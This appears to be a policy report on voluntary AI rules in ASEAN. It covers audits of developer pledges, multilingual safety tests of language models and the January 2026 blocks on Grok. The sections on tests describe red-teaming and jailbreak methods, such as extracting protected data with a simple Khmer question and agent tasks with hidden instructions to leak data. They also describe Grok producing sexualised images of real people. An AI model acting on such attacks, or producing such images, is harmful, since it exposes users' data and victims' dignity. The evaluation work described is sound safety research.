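Companies can follow ASEAN's guides even where no government has written them into law. But the best audits of voluntary AI commitments cover large, mostly American developers, not the banks, shops and hospitals that use AI in Southeast Asia. The auditors found that companies kept some promises far better than others and that many promises were too vague to check.

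### Why governments choose soft law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treat the hardness of law as a matter of degree that depends on how precise the rules are, how strongly they oblige, and whether a third party, such as a court, can decide disputes about them (Shaffer and Pollack 2010, *Hard vs. Soft Law*). ASEAN's AI guides rank low on obligation and third-party dispute resolution, and mostly low on precision.

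Abbott and Snidal argue that governments often prefer softer agreements because these are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty, and help states with different interests to compromise when the future is uncertain, which describes ASEAN well. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, add that breaking a treaty exposes the violator to reputational damage and retaliation, neither of which compensates the other side. States may therefore choose soft law, accepting a few more breaches so that each does less damage. They may also choose it when they doubt that current rules will suit future conditions. ASEAN extended its guide to generative AI within a year, whereas its digital economy treaty took more than three years from the first talks to the signing.

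These theories are about promises between states. They help explain why ASEAN published guides, but a bank is not a party to those promises and needs its own reasons to comply.

### The threat of a binding law

One possible reason companies follow voluntary rules is fear of government intervention. Meyer's *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* describes a widespread assumption among scholars of public policy that industries regulate themselves, and do it satisfactorily, only when they face a credible threat of such intervention. ASEAN cannot make that threat, so it has to come from the member states. The threat is credible in Malaysia, where the government plans to introduce a bill within months, and much less so in Indonesia.

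The evidence that companies follow voluntary rules is mixed. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves if regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors. But they were also more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because a company that signs up under threat may only want to make the threat go away.

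Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on their promises, so self-regulation was least effective at the plants that most needed it. Because all the plants were bound by law throughout, the study is evidence about voluntary promises made in addition to a legal requirement. Short and Toffel conclude that such promises cannot replace ordinary enforcement. A Singaporean bank under inspection is more like these plants than an Indonesian retailer is.

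Soft law can weaken the threat of binding law. Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments and others sometimes promote one kind of law to counter another. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a discussion paper for the Philippines' year as ASEAN chair, recommends a "non-binding regional approach" that leaves governments free to set their own rules. It accepts new duties where AI creates material risks that existing law does not cover. Still, if companies can cite ASEAN's voluntary guides as a reason to postpone a national law, they have less to fear from ignoring the guides.

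### When a safety step pays

A simple model helps to separate these motives. A company takes a safety step when

C ≤ pF + M

where C is the cost of the step, p the chance that an authority detects its omission and imposes the penalty, F the size of that penalty, and M the commercial gain from taking the step.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank that screens loan applications with a Californian model is considering a yearly test on 500 past applications in each of its languages. The test would cost $40,000 and earn the bank $25,000 by identifying good borrowers whom the model would have refused.

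| Situation | Expected penalty, pF | Commercial gain, M | Cost, C | Does the bank test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guide | $0 | $25,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Fine of $100,000, 10% chance | $10,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Fine of $100,000, 20% chance | $20,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Suspension costing $1 million, 2% chance | $20,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Voluntary guide with a free set of test applications | $0 | $25,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

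The fine changes the bank's decision only if the chance of detection is at least 15%. A fine of $8,000, slightly more than the maximum Vietnam has set for its digital technology industry, would not change the decision even if detection were certain. A suspension that costs the bank $1 million would change it if the chance of detection were at least 1.5%.

The last row is the most encouraging for ASEAN. A guide cannot raise F, but it can lower C by giving companies a ready-made test, and it can raise M if customers start asking for the results. Companies don't need a guide to take steps that already pay for themselves, so voluntary rules make the most difference to steps that are only slightly too expensive.

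The bank's calculation leaves out the borrowers' losses. If the test would save borrowers $60,000 a year, its benefit to society would exceed its cost, but the bank would not receive those savings. This is the usual argument for a penalty.

The threat of a future law also gives a single company little reason to act. Suppose a strict law would cost each of 50 lenders $100,000, and one lender's testing makes that law one percentage point less likely. The testing is then worth $50,000 to the lenders together but only $1,000 to the lender that pays for it. Each lender has a reason to wait for the others to test first, unless an industry association can make them act together.

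The model leaves out several factors. Managers may not know M, since a bank seldom learns that someone it refused would have repaid. Some managers take a step because they think it is right, and the finding on explicit threats suggests that penalties can weaken that motive. A company can also carry out only part of a step, such as testing 50 applications instead of 500, or write a policy and not act on it. A small company may have no one able to run the test, however much it would gain from it.

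### The White House pledges

The most detailed audit covers eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect the models' weights from theft, reward outsiders who find faults, and report what their models can and cannot do. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024.

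*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

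The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%, though Apple had had only about five months to publish anything. Results varied just as widely between subjects:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Reporting what models can do | All 16 companies |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | Average of 92%, or 84% among the eight companies that make such models |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | Average of 34%, with eight companies at zero |
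| Protecting model weights | Average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic |

(The paper also gives 22.9% for the protection of weights, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

The cost model roughly predicts this pattern. Describing a model's abilities is also advertising, so M is high and every company does it. Guarding against theft by employees is expensive and wins few customers, and only Anthropic described a programme for it.

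The scores may be too low, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. They may also be too high, because the researchers counted companies' own statements as evidence and gave credit for constructive steps even when other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The companies' actual compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

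It also doesn't measure the pledges' effect, because many of the companies might have tested their models and published the results anyway, and there is no comparison with similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they had changed anything. The White House had not set up any way to monitor them.

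### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. They agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and, as a last resort, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of 20 signatories had still not done so some 18 months later, including all three of the Chinese signatories it counted (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI).

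*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall with known methods.

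Companies lost points for wording that let them decide later whether to act. Most wrote that they "may consider" a serious measure such as a pause, or would take it "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Some companies weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear explanation.

The 18% is not comparable to the 53% for the White House pledges, because Stelling and colleagues compared companies' promises with a demanding ideal, which one of them had helped to design, while Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises. A company may run careful tests despite having a poor framework, or ignore an excellent one. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. The paper proposes checks by outside reviewers, which Anthropic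 and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to arrange.

Some governments have started to penalize companies for violating their own AI frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law makes companies more likely to keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. For example, a developer could replace "we will test every model in Thai before release" with "we may consider further language testing", which is hard to violate. ASEAN governments that want to make voluntary promises enforceable would therefore also have to specify what those promises must include.

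### How many programmes have any enforcement

Voluntary AI programmes seldom include a way to enforce compliance. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University collected 634 of these programmes, published between 2001 and 2019 by governments, companies and non-profit groups. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Gutierrez reports that about 30% of them publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

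The 30% figure is generous. According to *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the same database, the mechanisms counted include staff training, internal committees and a budget, as well as outside verification. ASEAN's 2024 guide would probably qualify because it recommends ethics boards and company routines, though nobody outside the company checks them. Of the 634 entries in the database, 79% were principles, recommendations or strategies, and only 16 entries were certification or similar voluntary programmes.

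The database describes what programmes contain, so it cannot establish whether companies followed programmes with mechanisms more closely than those without. It also ends before the release of ChatGPT and the ASEAN guides. More recent figures suggest that the problem persists. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that most countries of the Global South, broadly the developing world, have only soft-law frameworks for AI. In the richer Global North, 42% of frameworks were non-binding.

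### Companies in Southeast Asia

It is unclear how many companies in Southeast Asia follow the ASEAN guides. ASEAN does not ask companies to register or to submit the risk assessment form in Annex A, so there is no official list of those that do. The US-ASEAN Business Council, an industry group that supports the guides, still listed the need to "operationalize" them among the region's gaps in April 2026, more than two years after ASEAN published the first one.

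The corporate examples in the guides and Singapore's assurance pilot show that some companies take the recommended steps, but they are weak evidence about other companies. The 2024 review by Singapore's central bank is better evidence, but it covers only selected banks, which have to satisfy a supervisor.

Surveys can reach many more companies, but the answers depend on who asks, whom they ask and how they word the question. Fong cites a 2023 survey of AI readiness by Cisco, which sells networking and security equipment that a company might buy to become readier. Cisco therefore has some interest in finding that companies are not ready, though this does not make its figures false.

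Survey results also depend on which companies reply. Suppose a researcher writes to 1,000 lenders and 200 answer, of whom 80% say they test their AI for bias. If only 20% of the other 800 do so, the true share is 32%. A larger survey with the same kind of respondents would have a smaller margin of error but would still overestimate the share.

The wording of a question can make an even bigger difference. Almost any company can answer yes to "Does your organisation follow responsible AI principles?" A company that hasn't tested its model will find it much harder to give a favourable answer to "When did you last test your model in Thai, on how many cases, and what was the error rate?", particularly if the researcher asks for the report.

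A researcher could measure the effect of the ASEAN guides by asking a random sample of lenders for completed risk assessments and test results from before and after February 2024. The researcher would also have to find out where each practice came from, because a bank in Bangkok might appear to comply with the ASEAN guides when it is using the Singaporean form on which Annex A is based, or following an instruction from the Bank of Thailand.

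### Large developers and ordinary deployers

The audits of developers probably overstate how well ordinary deployers comply with voluntary rules. Journalists, researchers and several governments read OpenAI's and Google's safety documents, so a broken promise can harm these companies even without a fine. A furniture retailer in Surabaya that screens job applicants with AI doesn't face this scrutiny, and it may not publish any document that an auditor could score.

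The White House group had a similar gap. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some of that gap is an artefact, since companies that mostly do not develop models had little reason to describe how they protect model weights. But the forum's members also received more public attention and had more staff for the work.

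Deployers under close supervision probably follow voluntary AI rules more consistently than other companies do. A bank in Singapore, for example, may follow non-binding guidance more faithfully than a famous AI developer keeps a public pledge.

Governments could make voluntary steps more profitable even without inspections. *Soft law 2.0* suggests tying compliance to benefits such as insurance or grants. A provincial government could, for example, keep its deposits only with banks that publish their AI error rates in each language. If that raised the invented bank's commercial gain from $25,000 to $50,000, the gain would cover the $40,000 test without a law or fine. The province would have to specify the test, or a bank could qualify by testing its model on 50 easy applications. The policy would also have no influence on lenders that did not want the province's deposits, and some of those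 might have the worst models.

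## How safely deployed models behave in Southeast Asian languages

A developer can follow its safety framework fully and still sell a model that gives worse answers in Thai than in English. Researchers and government institutes have tested for this by giving models similar prompts in several languages. Most of the models were less safe in Southeast Asian languages, but the gap was large for some and close to zero for others.

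### How a multilingual safety test works

Most of the tests follow roughly the same steps:

1. Researchers decide which harms to test for, such as fraud or racial stereotypes, and collect prompts that might bring them out. They often add harmless prompts to catch models that refuse too much.
2. Native speakers write the prompts in their own language or correct a machine translation from English.
3. The model answers every prompt, ideally more than once, because its answers vary.
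4. People, or another language model acting as a judge, apply a scoring rule. For example, an answer might count as unsafe if it helps the user commit a crime.
5. The researchers compare the share of unsafe answers in each language with the share in English.

A small translation error can change what a safety test measures. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an English prompt about forging handwriting. The Malay version used a word for "copy", which made the request sound more innocent. If a model refused in English but helped in Malay, the translation could be the cause.

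The scoring rule may also make a model look safe in a language it barely understands. In the same exercise, many answers in Telugu, an Indian language, counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question.

Model judges are cheap but less reliable than people. They disagreed with human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and at most about 5% of the Malay ones. In these cases, the answer often began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the model judge accepted it because of the warning.

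### The red-teaming challenge of 2024

In November and December 2024, Singapore's IMDA and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge on cultural bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an in-person round with 54 experts in language, culture and related fields from nine Asian countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. More than 300 people joined a later online round.

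The participants tested four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya, and SEA-LION, which the national programme AI Singapore adapts for Southeast Asian languages. They did not know which model they were using. They had to behave like ordinary users instead of attackers, and had at most three prompts to get a biased answer. They flagged any answer they thought was biased, and trained annotators accepted or rejected it.

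One participant asked a model for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners jailed for gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, in line with local stereotypes. A filter that looks for insults would probably have missed this. The same bias could seriously harm job or loan applicants if a model assessed them by name.

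Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers that participants flagged as biased in the in-person round, and 86% of the accepted answers took only one prompt to elicit. They accepted 49.2% of the flagged answers in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages, which include Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. These percentages are shares of flagged answers, so they don't measure how often the models gave biased answers. If a participant saw 100 answers and flagged ten, and annotators accepted five, the acceptance rate would be 50%, although only 5% of the answers were biased.

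The figures are weak even as a comparison between languages. IMDA's staff graded the English answers, while an annotator from each country graded those in regional languages, so part of the difference may come from how strictly each person graded. Participants could also reuse their English prompts in the regional round, and many were probably more fluent in their own language. IMDA calls the results indicative. The challenge is good evidence that ordinary questions can produce biased answers about Southeast Asians, but it is not good evidence of how often this happens.

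### Joint tests by the safety institutes

Vij and colleagues describe an exercise that was better suited to comparing languages, because every model received the same prompts. Government institutes from eight countries and the EU took part as members of an international network for measuring advanced AI. Singapore led the work and ran the tests on Project Moonshot, its free testing toolkit.

The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, of which only Malay is native to Southeast Asia. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Human judges found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Protection against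 jailbreaking was the weakest, especially outside English.

On privacy, both models were safer in at least one other language than in English, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

The safeguards generally held less well in Malay than in English. Some responses began with a refusal and then gave the requested help, and some drifted into Indonesian, English or even Japanese. A Malaysian company could check for these problems before launch. The findings are tentative, though, because the institutes ran the main test only once per language and had few annotators for most languages.

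### The same model in English and in seven regional languages

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) is the widest published comparison for the region. It covers English, Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese, Filipino, Burmese and Tamil. One part of the test consists of 600 general prompts from existing English tests, which native speakers made more natural after machine translation. The researchers collected three answers to each prompt and used the same safety filter, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, to judge the answers in every language.

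For Llama 3.1, the filter classed 9.1% of answers as unsafe in English and 16.4% on average in the regional languages. The rates in a real service would probably be lower, because 349 of the 600 test prompts (58%) were harmful requests, and a real service would normally receive a much smaller share of these.

Suppose 1% of the conversations, or 10,000, contain a harmful request, and that the model gives unsafe answers only to those. The English rate among harmful requests would be 9.1% × 600/349, or about 15.6%, and the regional rate would be about 28.2%. The service would give about 1,560 unsafe answers if everyone wrote in English and 2,820 if everyone wrote in the regional languages. The gap would therefore add about 1,260 unsafe answers per million conversations. The same calculation gives very different results for other models:

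| Model | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, regional average | Extra unsafe answers per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% | 16.4% | 1,260 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.3% | 13.6% | 910 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.1% | 8.2% | 700 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2% | 4.8% | 70 fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.6% | 2.8% | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 90 |

If 5% of conversations contained a harmful request, the numbers in the last column would be five times as high.

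The true gaps may be larger, because the judge, LlamaGuard 3, was worse at recognising harm in the regional languages. The paper's scores on human-labelled answers imply that the judge caught about 73% of harmful answers in English, 62% on average in the regional languages, and 44% in Burmese. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless answers in both English and the regional languages. The exact rates in the table are therefore doubtful, but false alarms are unlikely to explain why Llama did worse outside English.

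The gap seemed to narrow in newer models. It shrank between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 and disappeared between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, although the Gemma 3 model was also three times as large. The commercial models had almost no gap on these general prompts. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so it does not cover most of the models that companies were deploying in late 2026. Those may well be safer in Thai or Vietnamese, but confirming that would require running the test again.

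### Whose idea of harm

Translated prompts cannot test whether a model understands local dangers and taboos. Tasawong and colleagues therefore had native speakers write pairs of harmless and harmful prompts on 1,338 local topics, such as festivals, foods and public figures. One harmful Thai prompt was a request for misinformation about the danger that festival lanterns pose to aircraft.

Even strong models gave many unsafe answers to these prompts in the regional languages. The rate was 18.2% for GPT-4.1 and 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half the prompts were harmful, so these rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. They can't be compared with the English results because the researchers used different judges for the two sets.

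Another set of prompts concerned things that people in each country are not supposed to do. The annotators often disagreed about these, for example about criticism of the Thai royal family, and the researchers labelled such cases "sensitive". They counted sensitive answers as harmful when scoring safety filters, so a filter could lose points for allowing an answer that some Thais would consider legitimate political speech. A government that adopted such a test as a legal standard would have to decide whether it wanted to protect people from harm or from offence. The general prompts on crime and violence mostly avoid this problem.

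### Models built for the region

AI Singapore builds SEA-LION from existing models, so researchers can test it alongside them to see whether regional training makes a model safer. On the prompts about local topics, the third version was safer in the regional languages than the models it came from. The share of safe answers rose from 72.1% to 81.3% for the smaller model and from 70.9% to 80.9% for the larger one.

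The fourth version did not repeat this. It gave safe answers to 83.8% of the prompts, compared with 84.7% for Gemma 3, the model it is based on. Gemma 3 also judged the answers and may have favoured its own style. However, some of the benchmark's authors work at AI Singapore, so they had no obvious reason to make the new version look worse. The result still suggests that regional training helps most when the original model is weak in the region's languages.

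High scores on language tests do not show that a model is safe. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) evaluates a later version of SEA-LION on an updated form of SEA-HELM, a set of tests of linguistic and cultural competence. When *SEA-HELM* (2025) introduced those tests, their only safety task was to recognise toxic text in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino. A model could do this perfectly and still write toxic text when a user asked for it.

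### Safety filters

Many companies add a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. A filter is a cheap fix for a company that cannot retrain its model, but it needs to understand the user's language too. Tasawong and colleagues tested filters on the same 600 general prompts. The table compares OpenAI's moderation service, LlamaGuard 3 and the fourth version of SEA-LION used as a filter. The first figure is the share of harmful prompts caught, worked out from the paper's published scores, and the second is the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged:

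| Language | OpenAI Moderation | LlamaGuard 3 8B | SEA-LION v4 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54% / 5% | 79% / 12% | 95% / 41% |
| Indonesian | 40% / 4% | 73% / 12% | 95% / 52% |
| Thai | 36% / 5% | 71% / 12% | 96% / 51% |
| Vietnamese | 41% / 3% | 74% / 12% | 97% / 50% |
| Malay | 35% / 5% | 70% / 13% | 96% / 53% |
| Filipino | 22% / 2% | 71% / 15% | 98% / 48% |
| Burmese | 0% / 0% | 57% / 11% | 97% / 70% |

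At the setting the researchers used, OpenAI's service flagged nothing in Burmese. A company in Yangon that relied on it would have had no protection and seen no error message. SEA-LION caught nearly all harmful prompts, but it would also have blocked about half of the harmless ones in most regional languages, which few companies would tolerate. Companies could adjust the threshold at which a filter flags a prompt, but they would need examples in each language to do so.

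Filters also perform poorly on the mix of languages people use in Singapore. Singlish is a local form of English that borrows from Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, a Chinese language. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes RabakBench, a test made up of 1,341 Singlish examples, partly collected from web forums, and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The performance of the 13 filters tested fell significantly across these languages.

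RabakBench is deliberately hard, and about a fifth of its examples came from an automated search for text that existing filters misjudged. Those filters would probably do better on ordinary conversations. Three language models assigned the safety labels by majority vote. Their agreement with human experts was substantial, but the experts labelled only 50 examples for the comparison.

*SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a newer filter built for the region. The filter's developers also wanted to test it on images combined with text, but all the available safety tests of that kind were in English. So a Thai company whose chatbot accepts photographs would have to write its own tests.

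### Applications and agents

People mostly use models inside applications, which add instructions, filters and access to data. IMDA's second challenge, in 2026, came closer to these conditions by using simulated applications. Participants from 14 Asian countries, including every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste, tried to extract protected information from the applications. Observers from ASEAN's working group on AI attended.

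According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to obtain the information from an application in English, but only one simple question in Khmer, Cambodia's main language. This is one person's experience with one application, but GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the full study also found the weaknesses more pronounced in regional languages than in English.

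With agents, the difference between languages is less clear. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly fraudulent, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The better model passed 46% on average and the other passed 23%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the better model's results.

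An agent could fail without causing harm, either by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to complete it. In English, agents were unable to complete about 30% of harmless tasks. The exercise did not cover Malay, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese or Filipino, so the small lead it found for English may not hold for those languages.

A later test by Singapore and South Korea used 12 realistic office and customer service tasks. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* reports that agents sometimes completed a task correctly while mishandling data. A company that checked only whether its agent completed the task would miss the mishandled data.

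### Whether rules made a difference

None of these tests can show that an ASEAN guide made a model safer. GPT-4.1 was safer in the regional languages than Llama 3.1, but both were available in countries with the same guides. Their developers had different training methods, budgets and customers, any of which could explain the gap.

A better test would follow deployers under different rules over time. Suppose researchers sent the same test applications to banks in Vietnam and Indonesia before and after Vietnam's duties for existing high-risk systems in finance take effect in September 2027. If the error rate fell from 4% to 2% in Vietnam and from 4% to 3% in Indonesia, Vietnam's law might account for about one percentage point of the fall there, since the rest would probably have happened without it. Researchers would need to collect the first results before the deadline, though banks may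 already be preparing for it by then.

Such a comparison could also miss some of the law's effect. If a developer improved its model everywhere because of Vietnam's law, Indonesian borrowers would benefit too, and the difference between the countries would shrink. Researchers would also have to keep some test applications secret. Several existing benchmarks are public, so a developer could train its model on them and raise its score without making the model much safer in real conversations.

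As of early December 2026, no developer was known to have announced changing a model because of these tests, although prompting such changes was one of their purposes. Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* reports that IMDA meant to use its 2024 results to urge developers to fix their models. Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and AI Singapore cooperated with the 2024 challenge and may have used the data without announcing it.

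In both joint exercises, the institutes reported scores only for "Model A" and "Model B", so buyers could not tell which model was safer. Anonymity may have helped governments work together on methods. If ASEAN AI Safe ever hosts shared tests for the region, it will have to choose between keeping models anonymous and publishing results that buyers can use.

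## Cases in which Southeast Asian authorities acted against AI services

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. All three restored access within about three weeks, after Musk's companies promised stronger safeguards. These are the region's best-documented actions against an AI service, and they relied on general laws about online content and crime.

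### What Grok did

Grok has its own app and website and also works inside X, Musk's social media platform. In late 2025 and early January 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress someone in a photo or change their pose, and Grok posted the result publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or more than two a second. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the same group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

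Other developers' image tools generally refused such requests. Vergnolle repeats press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. On 8 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to VnExpress's *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). The limit reduced the number of people who could make the images, but each subscriber could still make as many as before.

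### How three governments cut access

Indonesia was the first to act. On 10 January, its communications ministry blocked Grok and summoned officials from X, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). The legal basis was the 2020 regulation on private online services, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*.

Malaysia blocked Grok a day later. Its communications regulator, the MCMC, had already sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards and better content moderation. It cited section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which makes it an offence to send obscene and some other kinds of content online. X's replies mostly described how users could report bad images, according to Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency. The MCMC found this inadequate because the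 danger came from the tool's design, and by the time someone reports an image, others have already seen it.

The Philippines announced its block on Grok on 15 January, and it took effect the next day. The telecommunications regulator told internet providers to cut access. OECD's *Philippines Bans Grok AI Over Child Safety and Deepfake Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that officials cited violations of cybercrime laws. The government acted even though X had announced on 14 January that Grok on its platform would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

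The three governments ordered local internet providers to block Grok, so they did not need xAI's cooperation. A provider can block Grok's website and app, but it cannot easily block Grok inside X without blocking X as well. Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said that the restriction covered only Grok, not all of X, Bernama reported. Some users could probably still reach Grok through X or a virtual private network.

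### The terms on which Grok returned

The Philippines restored access to Grok after five days. On 21 January its cybercrime agency said that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to The Star's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Taken literally, this would have ended all image editing. Two days later, officials described narrower measures: tighter limits on prompts about real people and stronger enforcement of xAI's usage policies, according to Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026).

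Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after Fahmi met representatives of X. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that X had confirmed the required safeguards were in place. Fahmi had told parliament the day before that, according to the company, people could no longer misuse Grok to generate sexually explicit or obscene images (The Vibes, *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*, 2026).

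Indonesia took the longest to restore access to Grok. Its communications minister was still waiting for proof of compliance in late January, according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). The ministry restored access on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing several layers of safeguards. Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes an official who called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision".

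It is unclear how thoroughly anyone checked these promises before access returned. The clearest claim comes from the Philippines, where Renato Paraiso of the cybercrime agency said officials had checked xAI's safeguards and were satisfied, according to the technology site gizguide (2026). Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) says several agencies carried out a technical assessment before access returned, while the Daily Tribune places such an assessment before the ban. No known published account describes the prompts officials tried or how often Grok refused them. Malaysia and Indonesia are not known to have published test results either.

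The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters test of Grok's safeguards, in which Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said that the person had not consented. Reporters ran the tests from the United States and Britain in January, some after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access to Grok. X may have set stricter limits in Southeast Asia, so the result doesn't prove that X broke its promises there, but it is a good reason not to accept a company's letter as evidence that a safeguard works.

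A regulator could run a similar test cheaply. Suppose Indonesian officials used photos of 20 consenting adult colleagues and tried ten requests on each, some in Indonesian and some in English. If Grok refused all 200, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, since a model that failed that often would pass such a test about 5% of the time. At that rate, 200,000 such requests a day would produce about 3,000 images. The officials would need to repeat the test, especially after xAI updated the model.

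### Britain and the EU on the same facts

British and EU authorities had the same evidence and greater power to impose fines, but neither blocked Grok:

| Authority | Early steps in 2026 | Grok blocked | Access restored | Known result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Block and summons on 10 January | 10 January | 1 February | Written promises, continued supervision |
| Malaysia | Notices on 3 and 8 January | 11 January | 23 January | Promises, continued monitoring |
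| Philippines | Announcement on 15 January | 16 January | 21 January | Promises, continued monitoring |
| Britain | Contact with X on 5 January, investigation from 12 January | No | Not applicable | Investigation still open |
| EU | Formal investigation from 26 January | No | Not applicable | Investigation still open |

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, started quickly but was slower afterwards. It contacted X on 5 January and gave the company four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK’s Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator must gather evidence, issue provisional findings and hear the company's response before it decides. It can then fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. To block a service, it must persuade a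 court that this is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm.

Malaysia sent its notices to both X and xAI. Britain's Ofcom could pursue X for what appeared on the platform, but not xAI for how it built the model, because it determined in February that xAI was outside the scope of its investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* adds that British law limited action against standalone chatbots.

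Ofcom's slower process included better checks. In February and March Ofcom planned to have its own researchers test Grok on X, using accounts and devices it controlled. It can also fine a company that fails to answer its questions accurately. During the investigation it found that accounts with no age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this at once. That fault was not directly related to the Grok reports and might have gone unnoticed if Ofcom had closed the case after receiving a letter from X.

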